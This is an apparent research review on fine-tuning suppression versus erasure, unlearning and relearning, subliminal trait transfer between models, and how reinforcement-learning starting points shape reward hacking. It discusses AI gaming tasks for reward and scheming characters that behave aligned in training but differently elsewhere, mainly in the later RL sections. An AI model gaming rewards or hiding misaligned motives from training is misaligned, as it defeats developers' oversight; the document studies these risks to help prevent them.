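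When a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, the model still represented it like its synonyms and predicted the rest correctly. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

Varying the learning rate $\eta$ shows why. With the Adam optimiser, each step changes a weight by roughly $\eta$, so in $t$ steps the weight moves about $\eta t$ if all the steps go the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. The time to suppression scaled as $1/\eta$ and the time to erasure as $1/\eta^2$, so at a third of the learning rate, suppression takes three times as long and erasure nine times. Erasure thus looks like a by-product of noise. It continued at the same pace when the team stopped the loss from further lowering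 the probability of expansions that were already rare, and a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights prevented it. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights towards zero, could make erasure happen sooner.

This fits the earlier result that only a high learning rate destroyed the compiled counting program, although that experiment used a different optimiser. It also means that fine-tuning can have only suppressed a behaviour at one point in a training run and have removed it at another.

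In natural language the gap may be much narrower. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then continued in English only. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, and its internal handling of French began to deteriorate after about step 100, when it had seen only a thousandth as much text as in pretraining. They also fine-tuned two code models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single formatting style, and found similar gaps only in some cases. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

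### Does fast return prove that nothing was removed?

Researchers often treat the quick recovery of a behaviour as proof that it was only suppressed. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), for example, describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions then raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%, so the paper concludes that the harmful abilities were suppressed and not fully erased. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar rebound in Qwen3-8B on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Unlearning cut accuracy from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 steps of retraining raised it to 61.0%.

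Inferring from fast relearning that a model retained something requires a comparison with a model that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two nearly matched. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network trained from random weights to copy the same outputs did not have this advantage. Since all three models behaved alike before the Korean training, the faster learning must have come from something left in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

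Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled out another explanation, which is that retraining simply teaches the material again. They define removal through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal means

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

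If fine-tuning has removed a fact, the weights should contain no information about it, for example about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. In one test, Llama 3 8B was made to unlearn a set of facts, then retrained on some of them and asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. The model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining, so most of the information was still in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise finds that forgotten content can return after training on harmless data that does not contain it.

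Without such controls, a fast return may have causes other than retention, such as related knowledge. In Luo and colleagues' language experiment, a model that had seen only English learned French faster than a randomly initialised one, so a comparison with training from scratch exaggerates how much French a model has retained. After 1,000 or more steps of English, the model that had once known French relearned it almost as slowly as the English-only model learned it. In one run of the grammar experiment, the top-level rules still came back faster than from scratch after the internal signs of the deleted expansions had gone, perhaps because of the rules that the model had kept.

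Slow relearning doesn't prove that a behaviour was removed either. In the same run, the bottom-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while their representations were intact, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing a subject during pretraining made that subject harder to teach later than leaving it out altogether, so a model can relearn something more slowly than a model that never knew it would learn it.

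A damaged model can also look as if it has forgotten. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some regained little of the target knowledge because their general behaviour had collapsed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) excluded such models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Among the rest, recovery correlated weakly with the total distance the weights had moved (−0.36) and more strongly with a score for whether the changes fell on weights that mattered more for the target knowledge than for everything else (−0.78).

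These tests are harder to apply to character traits. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that can't be predicted from one another, but the signs of a trait can be, which is why narrow training spreads. If a model retrained to lie about money also starts to lie about health, an old trait may have resurfaced or a new one may be spreading. Giving the same retraining to a copy pretrained without the trait could distinguish the two explanations. Experiments that quickly realign misaligned models need a similar control, a model with the same general training but no earlier safety training. If a few hundred good examples worked just as well on that model, the quick realignment would not be evidence that safety training had survived.

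## How can a trait pass between models through unrelated data?

A behaviour stored in a model's weights can leave traces in unrelated text that the model writes. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment on subliminal learning, a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls through such traces. A short calculation explains much of the effect when the two models start from the same weights.

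### The number experiment

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) includes an example prompt that gives the numbers 998, 799 and 388 and asks for 30 random three-digit numbers. The answer begins 345, 210, 789. In the standard version of the experiment, a system prompt assigns the teacher a favourite animal, and the student trains on about 10,000 of the teacher's answers, all containing only numbers. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

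In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for the control student and 91.1% for the student of the cat-loving teacher. Training on numbers therefore does not have this effect by itself. Results this strong are not typical, however. When Morgulis and Hewitt tried the system-prompt method on four models, it worked to a meaningful extent only in Qwen.

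### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the simplest case, in which the teacher and student each take one small step from the same weights $\theta_0$. When the student's loss is squared error, the argument has four steps.

1. The teacher takes a small step that reduces its own loss $L$, for instance a loss that rewards liking owls. Its weights become $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$.
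2. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J_x \Delta$. The matrix $J_x$ records how strongly each output on $x$ responds to each weight.
3. The student takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, towards the teacher's outputs on $x$. Its weights change by $\eta\varepsilon\, J_x^{T} J_x \Delta$.
4. Comparing the two changes gives

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\varepsilon\, J_x^{T} J_x \Delta\right) = \eta\varepsilon\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

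A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever $x$ is. Because $\Delta$ points downhill on $L$, the student's value of $L$ falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the teacher's outputs for $x$.

The argument needs identical starting weights and updates small enough for the approximations in steps 2 and 3 to hold. It also assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs. A student that sees only sampled tokens gets the same result on average, but filtering the samples can change that average. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem is local and doesn't guarantee that later updates stay aligned. A teacher that has moved further from the starting weights gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of that change.

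### An example with three weights

In one toy example, the teacher and student are both deep linear networks with one hidden unit and two outputs. The hidden unit computes $wx$, the "owl" output is $awx$ and the "number" output is $bwx$. Both networks start with $w = 1$, $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, so the owl output for $x = 1$ is 2.

The teacher takes a step of size 0.05 that raises its owl output for $x = 1$. This changes $w$ to 1.10 and $a$ to 2.05 but leaves $b$ unchanged, because $b$ doesn't affect the owl output. The student then trains only on the number output, and on a different input, $x = 3$. The teacher's number output there is −3.3 and the student's is −3. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step changes the student's $w$ to 1.045 and its $b$ to −1.045. This raises the student's owl output for $x = 1$ from 2 to 2.09, although the student never trained on that output.

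The trait passes through $w$, which both outputs use. To first order, the student's owl output rises by $\eta\varepsilon a^2 b^2 x^2$, so the signs of $a$, $b$ and $x$ don't matter as long as teacher and student share them. A student that starts with $a = -2$ learns the same $w$, but its owl output falls from −2 to −2.09. A student that starts with $b = 1$ has a number output of the wrong sign, and correcting it lowers $w$ to 0.055 and the owl output from 2 to 0.11.

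### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues built a larger version of this example using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats it with a network that passes each image through two hidden layers of 256 units to 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify real digits and gets no training on the three extra outputs, which change only because the hidden layers change. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels.

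Over 100 runs, the students then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues ran the control with a smaller network. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for students with different starting weights and 8.4% for an untrained network. Accuracy reached 73.1% when only the hidden layer could change, but stayed at 8.4% when only the weights of the extra outputs could. The ability to classify digits therefore passes through the shared part of the network, as in the example.

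These students take many training steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared, at every step, the gradient from matching the extra outputs with the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. This slight agreement was enough for the students to learn to recognise digits. When they removed the part of each step that agreed with the digit-recognition gradient, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students still matched the extra outputs just as well. Holding the students' extra outputs near their starting values early in training lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

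Sharing all starting weights is sufficient for transfer but not strictly necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random hidden layers and kept only the output weights in common. Transfer became less efficient but still worked when there were enough extra outputs, even if the student was a different type of network. Giving the digit outputs new random weights stopped transfer completely. The three-weight example behaves the same way. A student with $w = 0.5$ but the teacher's original $a$ and $b$ raises its owl output from 1 to 1.54 in one step, because matching the number output moves its $w$ towards the teacher's. The different starting weights in Li and colleagues' control presumably included the output weights, which would explain why transfer failed there.

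### Steering vectors in language models

The theorem starts from a change in the teacher's weights. In most of the language-model experiments, however, the preference comes from a system prompt and the teacher's weights are the same as the student's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. They measured it as

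$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation and $s$ the system prompt. They then measured how far fine-tuning on the numbers had shifted the student's activations, and found a shift in a similar direction.

Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a teacher without that prompt made its numbers transfer the trait. In the student, undoing the shift along the learned direction at one layer removed over half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to Qwen did not make it name the animal, and none of these four traits transferred to students. Students also learned random vectors, but these didn't correspond to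 any recognisable trait.

Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector to make the teacher produce a chosen phrase, then added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. When a student was trained on those numbers, its activations shifted along the same vector, mainly at the layers where they had added it to the teacher. They could also recover a similar vector from the numbers alone. This worked for whole sentences such as "AI is superior to humans", although the students rarely said them. The recovery method failed on numbers from teachers with a system prompt, so a prompt may act less like a single vector than this experiment suggests.

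A single vector also doesn't capture everything that can pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred learned skills, including counting letters. On counts larger than any in the teacher's training data, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while the best single vector the researchers could train scored zero.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and Blank and colleagues concluded that it also needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Morgulis and Hewitt then obtained transfer without LoRA and, separately, with plain gradient descent, after searching for suitable learning rates. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*,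 obtained it with neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser. So neither is essential, but both can affect whether a particular experiment finds transfer. The context can too, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the preference weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. The persona hierarchy model would predict this.

### Low-rank structure in the outputs

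Another explanation uses only a model's output probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges them in a table with a row for each opening text and a column for each possible continuation. The table has approximately low rank, so a limited list of numbers for each row and column is enough to reconstruct most entries. In lecture notes, Syla and Li (2026) report that lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the table. They also report that the structure is absent in an untrained network and appears during pretraining. Resolution counts this among its evidence for low-dimensional structure. But the 10,000 dimensions also have to cover language, topic and everything else that affects a continuation, so they provide little evidence about how many dimensions character needs.

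*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) applies this structure to subliminal learning. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$, it assumes that

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ summarises the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ the exchange. If $\varnothing$ is an empty system prompt, then loving owls corresponds to the direction $v = \phi(\text{owls}) - \phi(\varnothing)$, and

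$$\log P(r \mid p, \text{owls}) - \log P(r \mid p, \varnothing) \approx v \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

When an owl-loving teacher writes $r$, the left side averages to a KL divergence, which is positive or zero, so the lists of numbers lean slightly towards $v$ on average. Fine-tuning moves the student's default, $\phi(\varnothing)$, along the sum of all the $\psi$ vectors. Suppose each of 10,000 examples contributes 0.05 along $v$, plus random variation of typical size 1. The consistent part adds up to 500 and the random part only to about 100, so the student moves towards loving owls even though no single example reveals the preference.

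The left side is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. Under the model's probabilities, the numbers are weak evidence that the speaker loves owls, so persona selection can still accommodate the result. But the link between owls and certain numbers can be an accident of one network's weights rather than a pattern in anything people wrote.

The theory assumes that fine-tuning mostly leaves the $\psi$ vectors alone and that different models have roughly the same ones, which is a working hypothesis. It predicts that ordinary data should contain hidden signals too. To test this, researchers took a standard preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$, and kept the examples with the highest values of

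$$\log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p, s)}{P(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}.$$

These are the examples where the system prompt $s$ most strongly favours the preferred response. The researchers removed any that mentioned the target behaviour and trained a student on the rest with no system prompt. The target behaviours included love of an animal, a harmful persona, and answering in a foreign language after training on English alone. Tang and colleagues cite this work as a case in which preferences passed between different model families, which shared $\psi$ vectors would allow.

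### Between different models

Traits pass through number sequences much less easily between different models. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because the same preference affects unrelated text differently in each model. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

Tang and colleagues tested how closely two models must match for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

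| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

All four shares are well above chance, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. Without them, though, the typical effect is small even among the successful students, and the strongest cases often came from long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

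Some of the signal in these small models comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues measured those frequencies and built new sequences by drawing numbers at random to match them. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier studies, shuffling the numbers generated by larger chat models removed most of the effect, so what carries the signal seems to differ between models.

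They also found that, during pretraining, a model's ability to pass on a trait develops separately from its ability to pick one up. A Pythia checkpoint from 85,000 steps was better at passing on traits than at picking them up. A model that doesn't pick up a trait from one teacher may therefore still pick it up from another.

### What the teacher and the data each contribute

In the theorem, the student's step is $\eta\varepsilon\, J_x^{T} J_x \Delta$. The teacher supplies $\Delta$, and the inputs determine $J_x$, which controls how much of $\Delta$ reaches the student. Askin and colleagues separated the effects of the teacher and the inputs experimentally, using teachers they had misaligned on one combination of topic and task, such as medical advice.

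This is impossible with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, where the teacher provides both the text and the signal. Distillation, which trains a student to match a teacher's token probabilities, allows someone else to write the text. In the off-policy version, the student matches the teacher's full probabilities on text that already exists. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each token that the student chose. The student then minimises

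$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ is a response that the student wrote, and $\pi_S(y)$ and $\pi_T(y)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give it.

The table shows the average share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students after training on two kinds of prompt. The original model's share was 6.7%, and the misaligned teachers' was 83.3%.

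| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Training on mathematics transferred far less misalignment, although each pass through the data had more than six times as many examples. The students were still three to five times as misaligned as the original model. Even off-policy distillation on the correct textbook solutions, which no misaligned model had written, produced 21.8% misalignment. In a separate test, removing misaligned responses from the student's own text made no difference to on-policy distillation.

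General prompts are less "unrelated" than number sequences, however, because they include requests for advice, which resemble the test questions. Distillation also gives the student information that isn't in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the probabilities that the student had to match, on-policy transfer of an animal preference dropped sharply. Ordinary language doesn't always transfer a trait better than numbers do, and the best data seems to depend on the trait. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, random numbers led to 90.8% cat answers and medical questions to only 34.3%.

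The teacher largely determined where the misalignment appeared. Askin and colleagues took one Qwen3-14B teacher misaligned on medical tutoring and another misaligned on sports summaries, then swapped the text on which each supervised its student. Students of the tutoring teacher averaged 52.8% misaligned answers when supervised on text from the tutoring model and 51.7% when supervised on text from the sports model. Students of the sports teacher averaged 12.8% with the tutoring model's text and 16.4% with the sports model's. An aligned teacher could even realign a misaligned student while scoring the same harmful responses that had misaligned it.

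## How much does reinforcement learning depend on where it starts?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model has to produce a behaviour before a reward can strengthen it, whereas a student model can learn behaviour it has never shown because its teacher supplies the training signal. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, studies whether a well-prepared starting checkpoint can keep a model aligned through the RL that follows. Its toy model is a choice among a few fixed actions, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

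### The update for a choice among a few actions

Suppose a model chooses action $i$ with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the action's logit. An action can stand for a whole response or a way of solving a task. If action $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the expected reward is $\bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ increases $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i \pi_j$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

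$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The difference $r_i - \bar r$ is the action's advantage. Gradient ascent in very small steps therefore changes each logit at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, where one unit of time is $1/\varepsilon$ steps at learning rate $\varepsilon$.

Two actions that both earn the top reward $r^*$ have the same advantage, so the likelier one gains faster:

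$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r^* - \bar r).$$

This is positive as long as a worse action keeps the average below $r^*$. In the invented example below, actions A and B both earn 1 and action C earns 0.

| Time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 9 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 3.5 |
| 32 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 6 |
| 670 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% | 26 |

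A's lead over B grows without limit, though it grows slowly once failures are rare, because the average reward is then close to $r^*$. The changes to the three logits always add up to zero, so as C's logit falls without limit, A's or B's must rise without limit. It must be A's, because $e^{-\theta_B} - e^{-\theta_A}$ stays constant and positive, which puts a ceiling on $\theta_B$. With enough training, a small initial preference between equally good actions therefore drives the probability of the less preferred one toward zero.

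### How long a rare action takes to win

With only two actions, let $p$ be the probability of the better one and $g$ its extra reward. Its advantage is $(1-p)g$ and the other action's is $-pg$, so the two logits move in opposite directions, each at speed $g\,p(1-p)$. The difference between them is the log-odds $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which follows

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2g\,p(1-p).$$

Integrating gives $L + \sinh L = gt + \text{constant}$. An action that starts below one half, at log-odds $L_0$, therefore reaches one half after

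$$t_{1/2} = \frac{|L_0| + \sinh |L_0|}{g}.$$

With $g = 1$, this takes about 54 time units from $p = 0.01$ and 6.6 from $p = 0.1$. For a rare action the time is roughly $1/(2gp)$, so halving the starting probability about doubles it. Imitation, where the model trains on examples of the better action, depends much less on the starting probability. The log-odds would then follow $dL/dt = 2(1-p)$ and reach zero after 2.8 units from $p = 0.01$ and 1.5 from $p = 0.1$, because the model keeps receiving examples of that action however rarely it would choose it.

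The form of the equation depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a common method for RL on checkable tasks, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) solved this version for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Rate or Fate?*. On the same timescale, the better action reaches a probability of one half after about 10 units of time if it starts at 1%, and 32 if it starts at 0.1%. A starting probability ten times lower makes this take about three times as long, compared with nine times as long without the division. When several actions are equally good, the one that starts out most likely still comes to dominate.

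### Honest work against gaming the task

Geodesic Research applies the toy model to reward hacking. A model can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average, or it can game the task, which always earns 1.0, a gap of 0.2. If these are the only two actions, gaming takes about 270 time units to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 2,530 to reach 50% from 0.1%. A lower starting rate therefore delays gaming substantially but doesn't prevent it, because gaming earns the higher reward.

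Adding a third action, failing the task for no reward, makes early training look more reassuring. Suppose the model starts with 10% honest work, 1% gaming and 89% failure, so that the average reward is 0.09. The honest logit rises at $0.10 \times 0.71 = 0.071$ and the gaming logit at only $0.01 \times 0.91 = 0.0091$. Both actions earn far more than failing, so how common each one is matters more than the small difference in their rewards. By the time honest work has reached 97%, gaming has dropped from a tenth as likely as honest work to less than a hundredth. But the average reward is now close to 0.8, so honest work earns almost no more than the average while gaming still earns about 0.2 more, and the model starts to shift back toward gaming. A developer who kept training this honest model for the last few points of reward would eventually have one that games its tasks.

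Rad and colleagues describe the same danger in terms of the checker. They define $J$ as the share of good solutions it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with increasingly unreliable rewards, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to their theory, noise should only slow learning as long as $J$ stays positive. If "good" means honest and "bad" means gamed, Geodesic's toy has $J = 0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$. The same checker could have a positive $J$ on tasks where honest attempts nearly always succeed and gaming sometimes gets caught.

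### Sampling noise

The equations above average over every response the model might give, but real training samples only a few at a time. If gaming has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight responses includes it less than 1% of the time. A group of eight honest responses with equal rewards doesn't change the model, because every advantage is zero. But when the probability is 1% and one response in the group games the task, the log-odds move about 11 times as far as the exact equation predicts for an average step. These jumps average out when steps are small and groups are large, but when steps are large, an early jump can determine the outcome of the run.

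Geodesic simulated both cases. When two equally good actions started out equally likely, different runs ended with very different mixtures of them, and the mixtures varied more with small groups and a high learning rate. In the honesty example, some starting points that led to honest work under the exact equation led to gaming in a few sampled runs, because those runs happened to try gaming early. Developers who want to be confident of the result therefore need a better starting point than the exact equation implies, and one successful run is weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

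Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same drift in a toy with three correct answers. When the three started out equally likely, GRPO settled on an arbitrary one. Once an answer's probability is well below one over the group size, the model rarely samples it, so its probability is unlikely to recover. To counter this, they add a penalty that pushes correct responses towards equal probability. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, it raised the share of competition problems solved within 64 attempts by as much as 10 percentage points. Such a penalty would not always help alignment, because it would protect rare bad ways of getting the right answer as well as rare good ones.

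### Motives that look the same in training

A reward usually depends on what a model does and not on why it does it. Geodesic represents this by replacing actions with characters, each of which has its own behaviour on each kind of task. The model is then a mixture of conditional policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on character $i$. If training changes only the weights, they obey the same equation as before, with $r_i$ now the average reward that character $i$ earns on the training tasks.

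Geodesic uses three characters. One is aligned and succeeds, one is misaligned but behaves exactly like the aligned one on the training tasks, and one usually fails. The earlier table fits this case if these are A, B and C, in that order. Success in training rises from 60% to 92%, 98% and 99.9%. If A and B swap starting weights, these figures stay the same, but the misaligned character finishes with 96% of the weight instead of 4%. The two runs would have the same reward and would differ only on tasks outside training, where A and B behave differently.

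Geodesic also mentions a reason for optimism, which is that a scheming character may occasionally act on its real goals during training and lose some reward. The aligned character would then win even from a small initial weight. The two-action equation suggests that this could take a very long time. If the schemer earned 0.01 less on average and the aligned character started at 1%, the aligned character would need about 5,400 time units to reach 50%.

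In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved two general results about these weights, assuming that the characters stay fixed and do not all earn the same reward.

- **Concentration.** The weight of every character that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
- **Amplification.** If two characters both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio between their weights keeps growing.

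Concentration favours the characters that do best on the training tasks, whatever they do elsewhere. When several characters do equally well, the starting weights determine which one amplification favours.

Amplification depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step by its effect on the probabilities, each logit moves at the rate $r_i$, so equally good characters keep their original ratio. Natural gradient ascent would also greatly shorten the wait in the honesty example, to 23 units from a starting probability of 1% and 35 from 0.1%. The factor $\pi_i$ in the ordinary gradient is therefore partly responsible both for the protection a good start gives against gaming and for the risk that a bad start locks in a hidden motive. Real language models share parameters between behaviours and use optimisers such as Adam, and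 it isn't obvious how strongly this factor operates there. Geodesic lists other ways of representing the choice as an open question and says that its toy models don't prove these effects occur in language models.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob, to test whether RL selects characters in a real network. They prefixed each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Both state their name before the answer, so it is clear which one is speaking.

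The team presented each of 375 questions under both labels, with a response from each character under each label, which gave 1,500 transcripts. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on these transcripts until it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, under either label. Then they ran RL on 480 prompts with label A, rewarding only correct answers. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

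After RL on label A, accuracy under that label rose from 0.40 to 0.63, averaged over the seeds. Accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, because the model now nearly always spoke as Alice, who refuses under label B. The original Gemma model scored 0.65 on these questions, so RL had roughly restored an existing ability under one label and hidden it under the other. When the team ran RL on label B instead, the model came to speak mostly as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

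Doubling Alice's share should double accuracy under label A, but accuracy rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. The team later traced this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. A character with slightly more than half the probability then speaks every time, so small imbalances in the starting mixture look larger than they are. In preliminary runs at temperature one, which follows the model's actual probabilities, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60, as the theory predicts.

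The result also held when the team changed the model, the bad behaviour or the cues. The table gives accuracy before and after RL on one of the two kinds of question.

| Version | Questions used in RL | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, labels A and B | 40% to 63% | 40% to 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, labels A and B | 46% to 92% | 44% to 0% |
| Wrong letter instead of refusal | 40% to 65% | 40% to 15% |
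| No labels; RL on reading questions, test on science questions | 17% to 34% | 37% to 0% |
| Characters reason in English or Chinese | 38% to 87% | 55% to 11% |

The two-language version matters most for hidden motives because its characters have no names. One character reasons in English and answers correctly under label A, and the other reasons in Chinese and answers correctly under label B. RL rewarded only the final answer under label B, but the share of Chinese reasoning under label A rose from 40% to 95%, and the model mostly stopped answering under label A. RL selected a character and, as a side effect, changed how the model reasoned on prompts that weren't part of RL training.

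### More labels, and labels for years

With only two characters, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Barzdukas and colleagues therefore tried six labels, A to F, and 20 characters, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. They ran RL on labels A, D and F, which only one character answers in full. Nine others answer two of the three and earn about two thirds as much. The model converged on the character that answers all three, and its accuracy reached about 60% on the training labels and fell to zero on the other three. RL could similarly lead a model to distinguish its training tasks more sharply from other tasks, and to behave worse on the others, without the model planning to.

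In another experiment, the labels were the years 2024 to 2027, and each of three characters answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. The starting mixture consisted of 80% transcripts with a 2024 cutoff, 15% with 2025 and 5% with 2026. After RL on questions from 2025, the 2025 character accounted for 81% of responses. After further RL on questions from 2026, the 2026 character accounted for 96%. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The experiment is a warning about a proposed safeguard, in which developers keep retraining a model on its most recent real tasks. Each round could fix the latest failure and leave the next one in place. (Training order also matters for the goals of small agents in mazes, where the goals themselves can change.)

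The first round of RL is also a small test of amplification. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer questions from 2025, so they earn the same reward. If their ratio had stayed at 3 to 1, as in the transcripts, the 2025 character could have reached at most 75%. It reached 81%, which suggests amplification, though the ratio after fine-tuning may not have been 3 to 1.

These experiments show that selection can happen in a transformer, but they provide little evidence about how often it happens in models not built for the purpose. The team trained the refusals directly, and in most versions changing one early token, the name, changes everything after it. Even in this setting, fine-tuning took several attempts to produce a stable mixture in the two-language version. A model trained on ordinary text may have characters that differ less sharply between tasks, or that change during RL instead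 of only gaining or losing weight in the mixture.

### How rare is too rare?

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. The last column of the table gives the time the two-action equation takes to reach one half when $g = 1$.

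| Model | Before RL | After RL | Time to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10% | 109 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.7% | 167 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | never |

The results come in the order the equation predicts. Model size can't explain this order, since the largest model started at zero and learned nothing. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the quotation before reinforcement learning, so that they started between 8% and 43%, all four finished above 92%. Comparing four different models is still a rough test of the equation, because the same learning rate can affect each one differently.

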